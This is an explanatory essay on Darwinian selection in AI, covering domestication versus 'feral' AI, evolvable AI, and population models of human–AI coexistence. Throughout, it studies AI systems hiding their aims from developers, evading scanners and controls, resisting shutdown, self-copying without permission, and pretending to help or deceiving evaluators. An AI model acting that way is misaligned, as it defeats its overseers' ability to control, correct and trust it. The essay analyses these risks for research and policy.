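They therefore compare AI with domesticated animals, whose reproduction humans control. People decided to develop and release GPT-5; it did not emerge from slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself and that competed in the wild. People also have reasons to reject systems that are deceptive or try to dominate. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because breeders can want dangerous traits. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for lethality.

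An intelligent system might also learn what its developers are looking for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a reason to do this must already be selfish, so the argument is circular. They add that selection would have to make systems slightly more selfish over many generations without the developers correcting the trend. This is a good answer to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing. It is weaker if selfishness first appears for another reason, such as imitation of human behaviour in the training data, and selection only has to preserve it.

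Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich expect that AI systems would come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves unsupervised and competed for computing power and money over many generations. They call this going feral, after domestic animals that escape and breed without human control.

They also suggest that highly intelligent AIs might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would make the process less Darwinian, but humans would still have lost control of it.

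### How much selection is needed

Lewontin's conditions indicate whether selection can occur but not how much it can achieve. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, made this point with Price's equation, which in its simplest form reads:

change in the average of z = cov(w, z)

Here z is a trait and w is relative fitness, meaning the number of offspring an individual leaves divided by the population's average. The covariance, cov(w, z), is the average of w × z minus the product of their averages. Suppose half of all AI systems have some trait, so z is 1 for them and 0 for the rest. If systems with the trait leave 1.1 copies each and the others leave 0.9, the covariance is 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05, and the trait's share rises from 50 to 55 percent. The simple equation assumes that copies keep the trait, so the gain would disappear if developers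 designed every new system from scratch.

Yudkowsky used this reasoning to deny that corporations evolve in any important sense. They compete, go bankrupt and sometimes create new companies, but a new company only loosely resembles its parent, so the effects of selection fade within a few generations. In his example, a gene with a 3 percent advantage takes 768 generations to spread, while corporations have had perhaps ten. Their complicated features come mainly from human design.

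For selection to build complex adaptations, he concluded, individuals must copy themselves accurately and vary substantially in both their traits and their reproduction. The link between traits and reproduction must persist, and new individuals must frequently replace much of the population, over many generations. Self-copying machines might not meet these conditions. If their instructions were encrypted so that changing a single bit scrambled them, copying errors could not produce working variants for selection to act on.

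AI systems meet some of these requirements better than corporations do, because software can be copied exactly and modified easily. But a series such as GPT has had only a handful of major versions, far too few for selection among them to build anything complicated. Prompts and small programs can go through many more generations.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay replied that selection can have dramatic effects without building anything complicated. If a machine copies itself until a built-in switch stops it, and an error produces one machine without a working switch, that machine's descendants will keep multiplying, and a single step of selection is enough for them to take over. The reply applies especially well to AI because engineers already supply the complex abilities, so selection might only have to favour a version that lacks some restraint.

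### What selection acts on

Another objection, from the engineer Eric Drexler's *The Resource Frame* (2026), is that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), architectures and training methods. Developers keep what performs well on their tasks, and nothing in the process normally rewards a model for continuing to exist. A half-trained model that performs badly still provides information for improving it, whereas an animal that dies early contributes nothing further to its lineage.

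Drexler therefore doesn't expect AI systems to develop a basic survival drive by default. Models can still imitate people who seek power or fear death, because they learn from human writing. He regards this behaviour as a learned pattern that developers can change, whereas selection for survival and reproduction shaped every ability animals have.

In *Darwin's LLMs*, the blogger bturtel replies that natural selection doesn't require whole systems to survive. Organisms die while their genes persist, and the AI equivalent of a gene is a trait or pattern of weights that makes a model more likely to be copied. This is a good reply to the claim that AI cannot evolve, but it doesn't show that AI will want to survive. A pattern that people copy because it improves translation need not produce that desire.

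Selection for persistence is more plausible after training than during it. Hendrycks imagines two systems, one easy to remove and the other embedded in a company's work. The embedded one is likely to last longer, even if nobody trained it to preserve itself. Drexler's description of training is compatible with this kind of selection.

His own main worry is that AI will become extremely good at pleasing people in ways that harm them. He argues that social media algorithms, which have no goals of their own, have already increased engagement while causing addiction and polarisation. People could lose skills and influence through a process they chose at every step.

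### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the journal PNAS. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, like Butler's, from ecosystem scenarios, like Marshall's, where no human selects the systems. They warn that in ecosystems even very simple self-copying programs have evolved cheating and parasitism.

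They think some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem. One is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to rewrite one of them, and tests the result. The rewrites can also improve the agents' ability to write new code. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. He is right that this is still breeding, although people choose the tests rather than the individual agents.

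Evolvable AI could also inherit acquired traits, as in Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian case, because a system could save what it had learned and pass it to every copy. It could search for useful code instead of relying on random mutation. Müller and colleagues therefore expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms.

Their main objection to the comparison with domestication is that selecting for intelligence could make AI harder to control. Farmers select cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait helps them escape. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people or avoid restrictions. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control.

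The chess example shows that ability and a desire to escape are different things. But a chess program's skill applies only to chess, while skill at programming computers and persuading people would help a system escape. Selecting for general ability may therefore make an escape attempt more dangerous without making one more likely.

### When control selects for escape

Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control will favour whatever evades it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose 100 of a million self-copying programs can hide from a scanner, which destroys 99.9 percent of ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones. About 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones remain, so the hidden share of the population has risen from 0.01 percent to almost 5 percent. If the population grows back to a million in the same proportions and the scanner runs again, hidden copies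 make up about 96 percent of the survivors.

The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* reports the researchers' conclusion that human control of AI reproduction must be centralised and complete. The example supports early control, but it doesn't show that partial control is useless. If each program makes five copies per round and the scanner destroys 90 percent of them, the population halves every round and will die out unless a variant that can hide appears first. Such variants also have fewer chances to appear in a smaller population. Partial control worked against smallpox, which humans eradicated without preventing every infection.

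Müller and colleagues suggest that evolvable AI could bring about a new major transition in evolution. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith used "major transition" to mean a change in what evolves or in how it passes on information, such as the origin of multicellular organisms or of language. In the HUN-REN account, Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI might "replace or at least dominate humans".

The researchers argue that AI and humans use some of the same resources, so an efficient self-copying system will eventually divert resources that people need. They add that such a system need not be intelligent to cause harm, since even the rabies virus manipulates its hosts. But rabies has not displaced humans. AI could do so only if it kept growing until the shared resources became scarce and people could not stop it.

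### Whether buyers are breeders

Much of the dispute depends on whether market selection is closer to natural selection or to domestication. Each buyer chooses an AI system deliberately, but nobody chooses the overall direction in which AI develops. Müller and colleagues object that cheap copying and large numbers of users, hobbyists and competitors make AI development look more like ecology than farming. Boudry replies that domestication usually worked this way too, with countless people breeding dogs and crops without a central plan, and often without meaning to change them.

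Charles Darwin called this last kind of choice unconscious selection. A farmer who keeps the best sheep may only want a good flock next year, yet over generations the breed changes. Markets work in much the same way. A company that buys the most profitable AI agent may not care what future agents will be like, but its purchase helps shape them.

Boudry adds that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AIs will develop the same selfish character, just as dog breeding produced many kinds of dog. This is true of traits that buyers disagree about. Companies want agents for very different tasks, but nearly all of them want profit, so a trait that raises profit could spread through every kind of agent.

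The law partly determines whether profit favours harmful traits. Suppose an agent can earn its owner an extra £1,000 by breaking a rule, with a 5 percent chance of a £10,000 fine. The expected fine is £500, so an agent that breaks the rule earns £500 more on average than one that obeys. If the fine is £30,000, the expected fine is £1,500, and breaking the rule loses £500 on average. Buyers seeking profit would therefore favour agents that break the rule under the smaller fine but not under the larger one.

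Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as evidence that competition can improve safety. Passengers avoid airlines they consider dangerous, investigators study each accident, and regulators set standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

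But plane crashes are conspicuous and the passengers are among the victims, whereas many harms from AI could be hard to notice or fall on people who didn't buy the system. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two further differences: AI has so many uses that regulators may not foresee every danger, and its developers don't fully understand how it works.

Market competition counts as breeding because people still decide what to copy. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because buyers select for what benefits them and may ignore or never see the harm to others. Müller and colleagues point out that even if developers select for docility, platforms may later select for engagement and criminals for offensive ability. Boudry calls these the choices of human bad actors, which is accurate but doesn't make them less harmful. Unlike in an ecosystem, though, new laws or shifts in buyers' preferences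 can still change what spreads.

### Testing only outward behaviour

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary, which PNAS published in July 2026 with a response from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, and behavioural tests can easily miss rare failures.

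Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses. A test of 10,000 uses would have a 99 percent chance of finding no failures, but 100 million uses would produce about 100.

Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. They did have accidents, and his paper with Friederich mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous. But a company can give millions of users the same flawed model in a day, much faster than people can plant a bad potato variety. Still, the limitation may be less inevitable than Müller and colleagues claim, since researchers have made some progress in examining models' internal workings.

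### Deception

Müller and colleagues think that deception gives AI leverage over people, whether the deception evolved or came from training. An AI could use that leverage to gain new abilities, including the ability to copy itself with inherited variation. Deception would then help turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem.

Boudry thinks that present language models only appear to deceive. Like a model, a moth with false eyes on its wings has no conscious intention to deceive, but more copies of its genes survive when the trick works. He argues that a deployed model gains no comparable benefit and is continuing the kind of story found in its training data. Companies also retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception should make a model less likely to be copied.

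This may be right about the origin of the behaviour, but a false statement can mislead people wherever it comes from. Retraining also acts only on deception that someone detects. If 100 of 1,000 candidate models are deceptive and a test detects 90 of them, discarding those 90 reduces the deceptive share from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Repeating the test won't remove the remaining ten, because it cannot detect them, so developers need different tests.

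### How close the danger is

Boudry argued in a commentary that Müller and colleagues had exaggerated how close AI is to dangerous evolution. They reply that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and have made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities didn't come from evolution, but argue that they make an ecosystem scenario possible.

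The disagreement is narrower than it appears. Boudry says AI has been fully domesticated throughout its history, but he thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release self-copying systems, by accident or on purpose. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and security software, with well-behaved AIs helping to hunt the others. He doesn't expect human extinction, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, or predators their prey.

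These precedents are less reassuring if the machines don't need people. A parasite dies if it destroys its only host, and a predator starves when its prey becomes scarce, but a competitor for the same resources has no such limit, as Gause's experiments with *P. aurelia* showed. Boudry himself mentions that humans drove several large animals to extinction, though he attributes this to unusual intelligence and notes that feral AIs would face domesticated AIs as well as people.

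Domestication might also leave lasting effects. A reader of Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs keep many traits that people bred into their ancestors. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feralization in animals and plants, reports that domestication can make organisms less able to thrive in the wild, but that feral populations show domestication can be reversed. An escaped AI might begin with the docile habits it learned in training. If those habits made it copy itself less, selection would tend to remove them.

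### Precaution and measurable thresholds

In their reply, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, people should act according to the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

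Boudry objects that excessive caution also kills people. Opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of fossil fuels, whose air pollution killed many people, and several countries suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots although the disease caused far more of them. Planning only for the worst outcome ignores both its probability and the downsides of preventing it. The declaration itself is more moderate, because it asks for cost-effective measures.

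Even so, Boudry supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Boudry, Friederich, Hendrycks, and Müller and colleagues accept that natural selection doesn't depend on biology and that unsupervised evolution of capable AI would be dangerous. They disagree about whether commercial competition already favours selfish systems, how well breeding can keep AI under control, and how close an ecosystem scenario is.

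A letter published a week after the reply asks how anyone would recognise one. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to assess the whole system around a model for these properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It can produce variation, for example by rewriting or retraining itself.
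- Something selects among the variants, such as tests, sales or success at evading controls.
- It can act on its surroundings through the internet, cloud computing, robots or institutions.

They also want developers to record the lineage of each system, including changes to its memory and instructions. Their example is Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs. These revisions provide variation and persistence, but a single self-improving agent is not yet a population. It would come much closer to being one if it could start copies of itself that kept its changes.

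Some of the limits the letter proposes are definite, such as forbidding agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision. But it doesn't specify how much variation is too much, or how strongly market success must affect copying before the effect counts as a danger. Regulators could use the list to identify a system that has all five properties, but they would still have to decide what to do about one that has three or four.

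## Mathematical models of humans and AI as interacting populations

Soon after Hendrycks published his argument in 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen asked to see a model of it. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, Cowen wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of models, and that he couldn't see why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80 percent, had relied on verbal arguments.

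Cowen wanted any model to include the fact that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least at first, so AIs should evolve to please people. He also wanted it to let people offer AIs principal-agent contracts, which pay an agent by results when its employer can't observe everything it does. If AIs did no work under such contracts, people might stop investing in them.

### Helping people as insurance

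In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) asked when selection would favour AIs that help people even when this reduces their own growth. The individual in their mathematical model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances with the same inherited behaviour, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment. It lasts three months to a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations pass in one human generation.

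In a normal generation, an instance earns enough resources, such as revenue, to create m new instances. It can use all of them to copy itself, or use a fraction c to provide a service to people, such as public health work. Each generation has a probability p of a shock that hits every instance of a lineage at once, such as a failure of shared weights or of the power supply. After a shock, new instances come only from restoration. The lineage's own repairs provide hA new instances for each old one, and human help provides another hH for each instance that receives it.

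People restore a helpful instance with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. Lo and Zhao call s the targeting accuracy. At s = 1 people restore only the helpful instances, and at s = 1/2 they are equally likely to restore either kind.

Each lineage inherits a probability f that any one of its instances helps, so f is also the share of its instances that help. When people offer restoration but no other reward, the lineage's long-run growth rate per generation is

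p log(hA + (1 − s) hH + f r hH) + (1 − p) log(m(1 − f c))

where r = 2s − 1 is the gap between the two probabilities of restoration. The first part describes shocks and rises with f, while the second describes normal generations and falls with f. The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A lineage that doubles nineteen times and then drops to zero has nothing left, however good its average was. The helpful share that grows fastest is

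f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number, and 1 if it gives more than 1. The first term is the value of help as insurance against shocks. The second subtracts for human restoration that reaches unhelpful instances anyway, and the third for the lineage's ability to repair itself.

Suppose shocks have a probability of 2 percent per generation and helping costs a tenth of an instance's resources, so p = 0.02 and c = 0.1. The formula then gives these helpful shares:

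| Targeting accuracy | No self-repair | Self-repair a tenth of human capacity | Self-repair a fifth of human capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 90% | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the most favourable case, a fifth of the instances each give up a tenth of their resources, so the lineage uses 2 percent of its resources to help people. The probability of a shock is also 2 percent. A lineage that helped nobody would grow about 2 percent faster in normal generations but die out at the first shock.

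AIs stop being helpful once their capacity for self-repair exceeds about a fifth of human capacity, even if people target perfectly. With no self-repair, helpfulness still requires people to target with more than about 86 percent accuracy. AIs could therefore lose the incentive to help long before they could manage without people.

The formula assumes that instances of a lineage act independently, so that some help while others don't. Lo and Zhao also consider the opposite extreme, in which all instances do the same thing in any one generation. Such a lineage can't spread its risk by having only some instances help, and selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. With the same p and c and perfect targeting, their condition rules out helpfulness once self-repair exceeds about 0.6 percent of human capacity, instead of 20 percent. Copies of one model share their weights and may often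 act alike, so the table could be far too optimistic.

### Why shared benefits are not enough

In Lo and Zhao's model, the need for people that Butler relied on to keep machines kind is not enough to do so. Suppose machines' help makes people richer and better at maintaining machines, which makes every lineage 20 percent larger each generation, but a lineage whose instances all help ends each generation 10 percent smaller than it would if they did not. The helpful lineage then grows by 8 percent per generation and its unhelpful rival by 20 percent. After 20 generations, both have grown, but the ratio of the helpful lineage to the unhelpful one has fallen to 12 percent of its starting value, even though the unhelpful lineage's growth comes from its rival's help.

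This conclusion follows from the assumptions alone, for any values of p, c and hH. A benefit that multiplies every lineage by the same factor doesn't change their proportions, so only the cost affects the competition.

People can change this by rewarding helpful instances in normal times too. If the reward is a fraction B of an instance's normal yield, selection favours complete helpfulness whenever

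r × B ≥ c

The condition resembles the rule for helping relatives, with accurate targeting in place of kinship. If helping takes a tenth of the yield and people target with 90 percent accuracy, r is 0.8 and the reward must be at least 12.5 percent of the yield. The condition works even if shocks are very rare, and it expresses Cowen's first point mathematically.

But customers may reward an agent for profits it made by harming someone else, which lowers the targeting accuracy. Cowen's point therefore supports optimism only to the extent that people reward AIs for benefiting humans as a whole.

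### How the incentive can disappear

The helpful share depends on AIs needing human restoration and on people directing it well, and selection can undermine both.

A lineage could invest in repairing itself instead of helping people. Lo and Zhao compare the returns. Each unit of resources put into helping yields r × hH/c units of extra restoration, where c is the amount of resources that helping requires. With perfect targeting (hH = 1) and c = 0.1, the yield is 10. The lineage therefore puts nothing into self-repair if self-repair yields 9, and nothing into helping people if it yields 11. When the probability of a shock, p, is no greater than c, helpfulness disappears abruptly at the point where self-repair begins to yield more than helping.

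Growth in the number of AIs can have the same effect without any new technology. If people have a fixed total capacity for restoration, each instance's share of it shrinks as the AI population grows. Suppose self-repair starts at 5 percent of human capacity per instance. With perfect targeting and the earlier p and c, the helpful share starts at about 15 percent and reaches zero once the AI population has grown slightly more than fourfold. Human help would be diluted in this way if restoration meant replacing chips or supplying power, but not if it meant patching software, because one patch can serve any number of copies.

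People may also stop targeting, because checking how an AI has behaved takes effort, and if everyone benefits from helpful AI, those who skip the checking gain just as much. Lo and Zhao model two inherited human types, one that targets and one that restores AIs indiscriminately. If the benefits are fully shared, the targeting type dies out. If some of the benefit goes only to those who target, targeting can spread, but only once enough people do it. In the earlier example with no self-repair, helpfulness dies out unless more than 71 percent of people target, even if they never make a mistake.

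This is the least convincing part of the model as a forecast, because people don't inherit a fixed habit of checking AI systems, and they have ways to provide things that benefit everyone, such as taxes, regulators and professional auditors. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. The underlying problem remains, though, because voters or companies must also be willing to pay for a regulator.

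### Whether people would survive

Some helpfulness could persist and still be too little for people. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as

γ + Λ(f β₊ − (1 − f) β₋)

Here γ is human growth without AI, β₊ is the benefit of helpful AI activity, and β₋ is the harm of self-directed activity, which AIs devote entirely to their own replication. Λ measures the influence of AI, which rises with the number of instances per person. If that influence can grow without limit, and AIs can outgrow people without human help, people survive in the long run only if

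f > β₋/(β₊ + β₋)

If a helpful instance does as much good as a self-directed instance does harm, more than half of the instances must be helpful for the good to outweigh the harm. In the earlier example, with perfect targeting and self-repair at a tenth of human capacity, about 10 percent of instances were helpful. At that share, each helpful instance would have to do almost nine times as much good as each self-directed instance does harm.

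The prediction of human extinction depends heavily on β₋ being greater than zero. Lo and Zhao assume this instead of deriving it from competition over land, energy or income. If self-directed AIs used nothing that people needed, β₋ could be close to zero, and people could survive with very little help. In this respect, β₋ resembles the overlap coefficient in the competition equations.

Their definition of coexistence is also undemanding. It requires only that both populations keep growing, so people could lose their dominance completely and still count as coexisting with AI.

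People have some protection if AIs depend entirely on them for repair and their capacity to restore AIs shrinks as the human population does. If AI activity harms people, fewer of them remain to restore AIs after a shock, so each shock cuts the AI population more deeply. The harm then falls and the human population can recover. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the AI population collapses, people recover, and the AIs later grow again.

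In the model, this prevents the human population from declining to zero, though it may still fall a long way. The protection may be weaker in practice, because the equations allow a population to recover from any size above zero, while a real population reduced to a few hundred scattered people might not recover.

If AIs can repair themselves and grow unaided, the outcome may depend on luck. Two simulations started with identical populations and settings. In one, five shocks in the first human generation slowed the AIs while the human population grew. The larger human population had more capacity for restoration, which made helping more worthwhile, and the population kept growing. In the other, there was only one shock, the AIs multiplied faster, and the human population declined towards zero. Across 1,000 sequences of shocks, helpfulness reached the level people needed within ten human generations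 in 52 percent of cases. Lo and Zhao chose the settings for illustration, so this figure isn't an estimate of humanity's chances.

### What control selects for

People currently decide which AIs to deploy and fund, so they can also penalise unhelpful ones directly. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping people reduces an AI's growth by 10 percent, pretending to help reduces it by 15 percent, and escaping human control reduces it by 20 percent. Evaluators misjudge 10 percent of the AIs that neither pretend to help nor escape control. An AI that they judge unhelpful loses some fraction of its offspring.

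If the penalty is below about 12 percent, openly unhelpful AIs grow fastest, because the penalty slows their growth less than helping would. Between 12 and 56 percent, genuinely helpful AIs grow fastest. Above 56 percent, AIs that pretend to help grow fastest, because evaluators sometimes penalise helpful AIs by mistake but never catch the pretenders. The 56 percent limit would be higher if evaluators made fewer mistakes about helpful AIs. If pretending slowed growth less than helping, no penalty would make genuinely helpful AIs grow fastest.

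People also need to remain able to enforce penalties. Lo and Zhao suppose that people can either keep skills that work without AI, which slows their growth, or rely on AI and fail when it does. If independence reduces growth by 30 percent and AI fails in 3 percent of human generations, selection favours a population in which only 10 percent of people are independent. Reliable AI could therefore weaken human control more than unreliable AI would.

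When controls end, selection again favours whatever grows fastest without them. Suppose a fully helpful AI lineage leaves 5 percent fewer descendants per generation than a fully self-directed one, and people restore AIs indiscriminately. Over 50 AI generations, about one human generation, the size of the helpful lineage relative to the self-directed one falls to around 8 percent of its starting value.

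This can take a long time to affect the whole population if self-directed AIs are rare at the start. If they start as one in a million, they need about 270 AI generations, or more than five human generations, to become as common as helpful AIs. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of populations that had evolved under control, the helpful share stayed at 87 percent or more through the first human generation. It took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to its long-run level of 20 to 48 percent. People watching the first few decades might conclude that the AIs would remain helpful.

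### A model built on mutual benefit

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, treats humans and AI as partners that supply what the other needs. People provide data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and AIs provide memory, prediction and physical work. The variables are the physical security, trust and social acceptance of each person and AI, together with each AI's freedom to develop. With one variable instead of many, the equation is

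dx/dt = b − a x − ν x³

Here b is outside support and ν limits runaway growth. The coefficient a is the total restraint, including governance and penalties for conflict, minus the strength of mutual benefit. When a is positive, x settles at the same value wherever it starts, but when mutual benefit outweighs restraint, a is negative and where x settles can depend on where it starts. For example, with b = 0, a = −1 and ν = 1, x goes to 1 from any positive start and to −1 from any negative one.

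Chakraborty proves that stronger governance makes a single stable outcome easier to guarantee, but this follows directly from modeling governance as a restraint. The equations also move every variable in the direction that raises a shared coexistence score, so no AI or company can pursue its own advantage at the expense of that score. Any resting point counts as a "coexistence equilibrium", even one where people are badly off.

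The simulations use a simpler version of the model but are more informative because they allow AI to dominate. Chakraborty tried 1,225 combinations of starting levels for AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to AI domination, and 7 percent to a state in which neither side gained much. A high starting level of AI development usually led to domination. Removing governance lowered the coexistence index from 0.99 to 0.32. Excessive governance prevented domination but lowered the index to 0.35 because it also suppressed useful AI development.

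These percentages describe the grid of starting points, and Chakraborty did not set out to estimate real-world values. The simulations address lost dominance, which Lo and Zhao's population counts leave out. But the model has no competing lineages, so it can't show whether a partner that contributed less would spread at the expense of one that contributed more, which is the main threat to cooperation in Lo and Zhao's model.

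### AIs that design their successors

In Lo and Zhao's model, lineages pass on a fixed tendency to help. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) instead models AIs that each design the next one, which may have little in common with its designer. The possible designs form a branching tree that never returns to an earlier program. People control only fitness, defined as the computing resources they allocate to each program's descendants.

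A program's immediate fitness can be a poor predictor of its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's lineage has grown threefold and B's 512-fold. Harris calls the long-run average growth factor of a program's descendants its lineage exponent, and shows that lineages with lower exponents eventually become a negligible part of the population.

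In this model, fitness can fall towards zero if each AI designs a slightly worse successor and there are no other branches. Harris proves that average fitness will approach the highest reachable value under two further conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every AI must have at least some fixed chance, say 1 percent, of producing a "locked" copy that is as fit as itself and only ever copies itself. The locked copies then take over, so almost all the AIs in the population end up being ones that don't redesign anything.

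High fitness in AIs is good for people only if people reward the right things. Suppose an AI can earn up to 10 units of resources through real ability and up to 3 more by deceiving its evaluators. If ability and deception evolve independently and both conditions hold, selection pushes the population towards 13 units, which requires maximum ability and maximum deception. Harris suggests allocating resources based on objective tests instead of human judgement. AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by misleading people.

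Deception wins in this case because the model assumes that it adds to fitness and never reduces ability. If evaluators caught and penalised it often enough, it would no longer add to fitness. The proof also concerns shares of the population, which may not be what matters for safety. If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, a shrinking proportion of bad programs would do little to ensure safety.

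Harris doesn't model how many resources an AI would devote to designing successors. In Lo and Zhao's earlier model of adaptation, an agent whose only goal was speed would use all the computing power it could get to try more variants, while one that also had to account for the resources its search used would stop sooner. If speed determined which AIs spread, their growing demand for computing power and energy could bring them into competition with people.

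Harris's model also meets Cowen's first request, since people decide which programs receive resources. Cowen's second is still largely unmet, because the AIs in these models don't anticipate how people will respond and so can't weigh up the terms of a contract, bargain over them or look for loopholes. Harris also leaves out communication between AIs and the merging of their code, either of which could change which lineages succeed.

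### Quantities nobody has measured

Most of the numbers that determine these outcomes are unmeasured. Lo and Zhao know of no record of failures that match their definition of a shock, so p is highly uncertain. The cost of helping, the accuracy of human targeting and the ratio of AI self-repair to human restoration are also unknown, as are the effects of helpful and self-directed AI on human population growth. Harris's results depend on how much deception increases an AI's resources and how often AIs would produce locked copies, and nobody has estimated either quantity.

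Lo and Zhao tested how much this ignorance matters by drawing 400,000 random combinations of values. The probability of a shock ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent and the cost of helping from 2 to 50 percent, and they assumed no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured enough helpfulness for humans to survive in only 2.4 percent of the combinations. Using a more favourable range for any one of four factors (shocks, costs, targeting or the share people needed) raised this to between 5.5 and 20 percent, and doing so for all four raised it to 99.7 percent.

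The result therefore depends almost entirely on which ranges seem reasonable, and it isn't a probability of survival. The exercise is more useful for showing which changes matter. With the original ranges, adding a reward worth 20 percent of an AI's normal yield raised the figure from 2.4 to 36 percent. With no reward and self-repair at a tenth of human capacity, selection favoured zero helpfulness in 95 percent of the combinations.

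## Whether humans can keep their place by joining with their tools

Lo and Zhao's models treat people and AIs as separate populations, one of which may displace the other. But people have always changed along with their technology, so perhaps they will make AI part of their lives, as they did fire and writing. *Becoming human in the age of AI* argues that the adaptability that let *Homo sapiens* thrive on every continent will also shape how people evolve together with AI.

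### Niches that were always technological

Tool use is older than the genus *Homo*, and chimpanzees make tools too. According to *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies*, early humans may have been the first to keep and reuse their tools, which made tools a lasting part of the environment in which people evolved. Fire later let people use the hours after dark, and they seem to have spent much of that time socialising. On this view, the human niche has not been purely biological for a very long time.

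The philosophers Sabrina Coninx and Guido Löhr use the term "technological niche disruption" for cases where a technology upsets people's settled ways of living and small adjustments are not enough. People can then move somewhere the technology hasn't reached, learn the skills it requires, or change their surroundings, for example by regulating the technology or phasing it out. The result can be an improvement. For example, assistive technology may force a disabled person to reorganise their life, but the new arrangement may suit them better.

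This history is less reassuring about AI than it seems. Hammers and printing presses changed what people did, but people still had to operate them, so a human niche remained. An AI that can do the whole job might leave no niche for people.

Disruption also affects some people more than others. Companies develop many technologies, and most of the people who later have to adapt to them had no say in their design. Some can't afford to move or retrain. Humanity can therefore adapt to a technology while many people lose their livelihoods.

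### How two organisms became one

Humans could join with technology more closely than they do by using tools. In a transition in individuality, units that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger unit, and selection acts on the whole. Genes joined into chromosomes this way, and single cells joined into animals and plants.

The most relevant case is the eukaryotic cell, the complex kind of cell that makes up animals, plants and fungi. It began when two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium, formed an association that was probably loose at first. Eventually the bacterium lived inside the archaeon, and neither could reproduce without the other. Selection then favoured pairs that worked well together. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy. It lost most of its genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus.

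The archaeon changed too, though it didn't lose control as the bacterium did. *Relationship troubles at the mitochondrial level* explains that the genes of early eukaryotes probably lay loose in the cell, as in bacteria, and that the nucleus evolved later.

It is hard to see how such a union starts, because two organisms with separate interests have no way of reproducing as a pair. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that outside circumstances can at first cause them to reproduce together. He calls this scaffolding and illustrates it with an experiment on two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green.

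The experimenters put mixtures of both strains in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 communities closest to an even mix, which looked yellow, and used each one to start two new communities. In a comparison group they chose the 30 survivors at random, and after 35 rounds the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over every community. The mixed communities persisted where the experimenters selected for yellow.

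Selection on whole communities therefore outweighed competition within them, but the experimenters had to impose that selection in every round. Rainey expects the partners in such a system to evolve their own ways of staying together, which would make the scaffold unnecessary. His evidence comes mainly from mathematical models.

### What people and AI would have to inherit

Rainey thinks people could build a similar scaffold for themselves and AI. A law could require everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy the contents of their devices to their children's. Human-AI pairs would then meet Lewontin's conditions without anyone needing to alter human genes.

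How a device is passed on matters more than the device itself. Suppose half of all families use an AI whose advice raises their average number of surviving children from 2 to 2.2. If children inherit their parents' AI, its share rises from 50 to 52.4 percent in one generation. If they instead use whatever is on sale when they grow up, the extra children don't increase its share.

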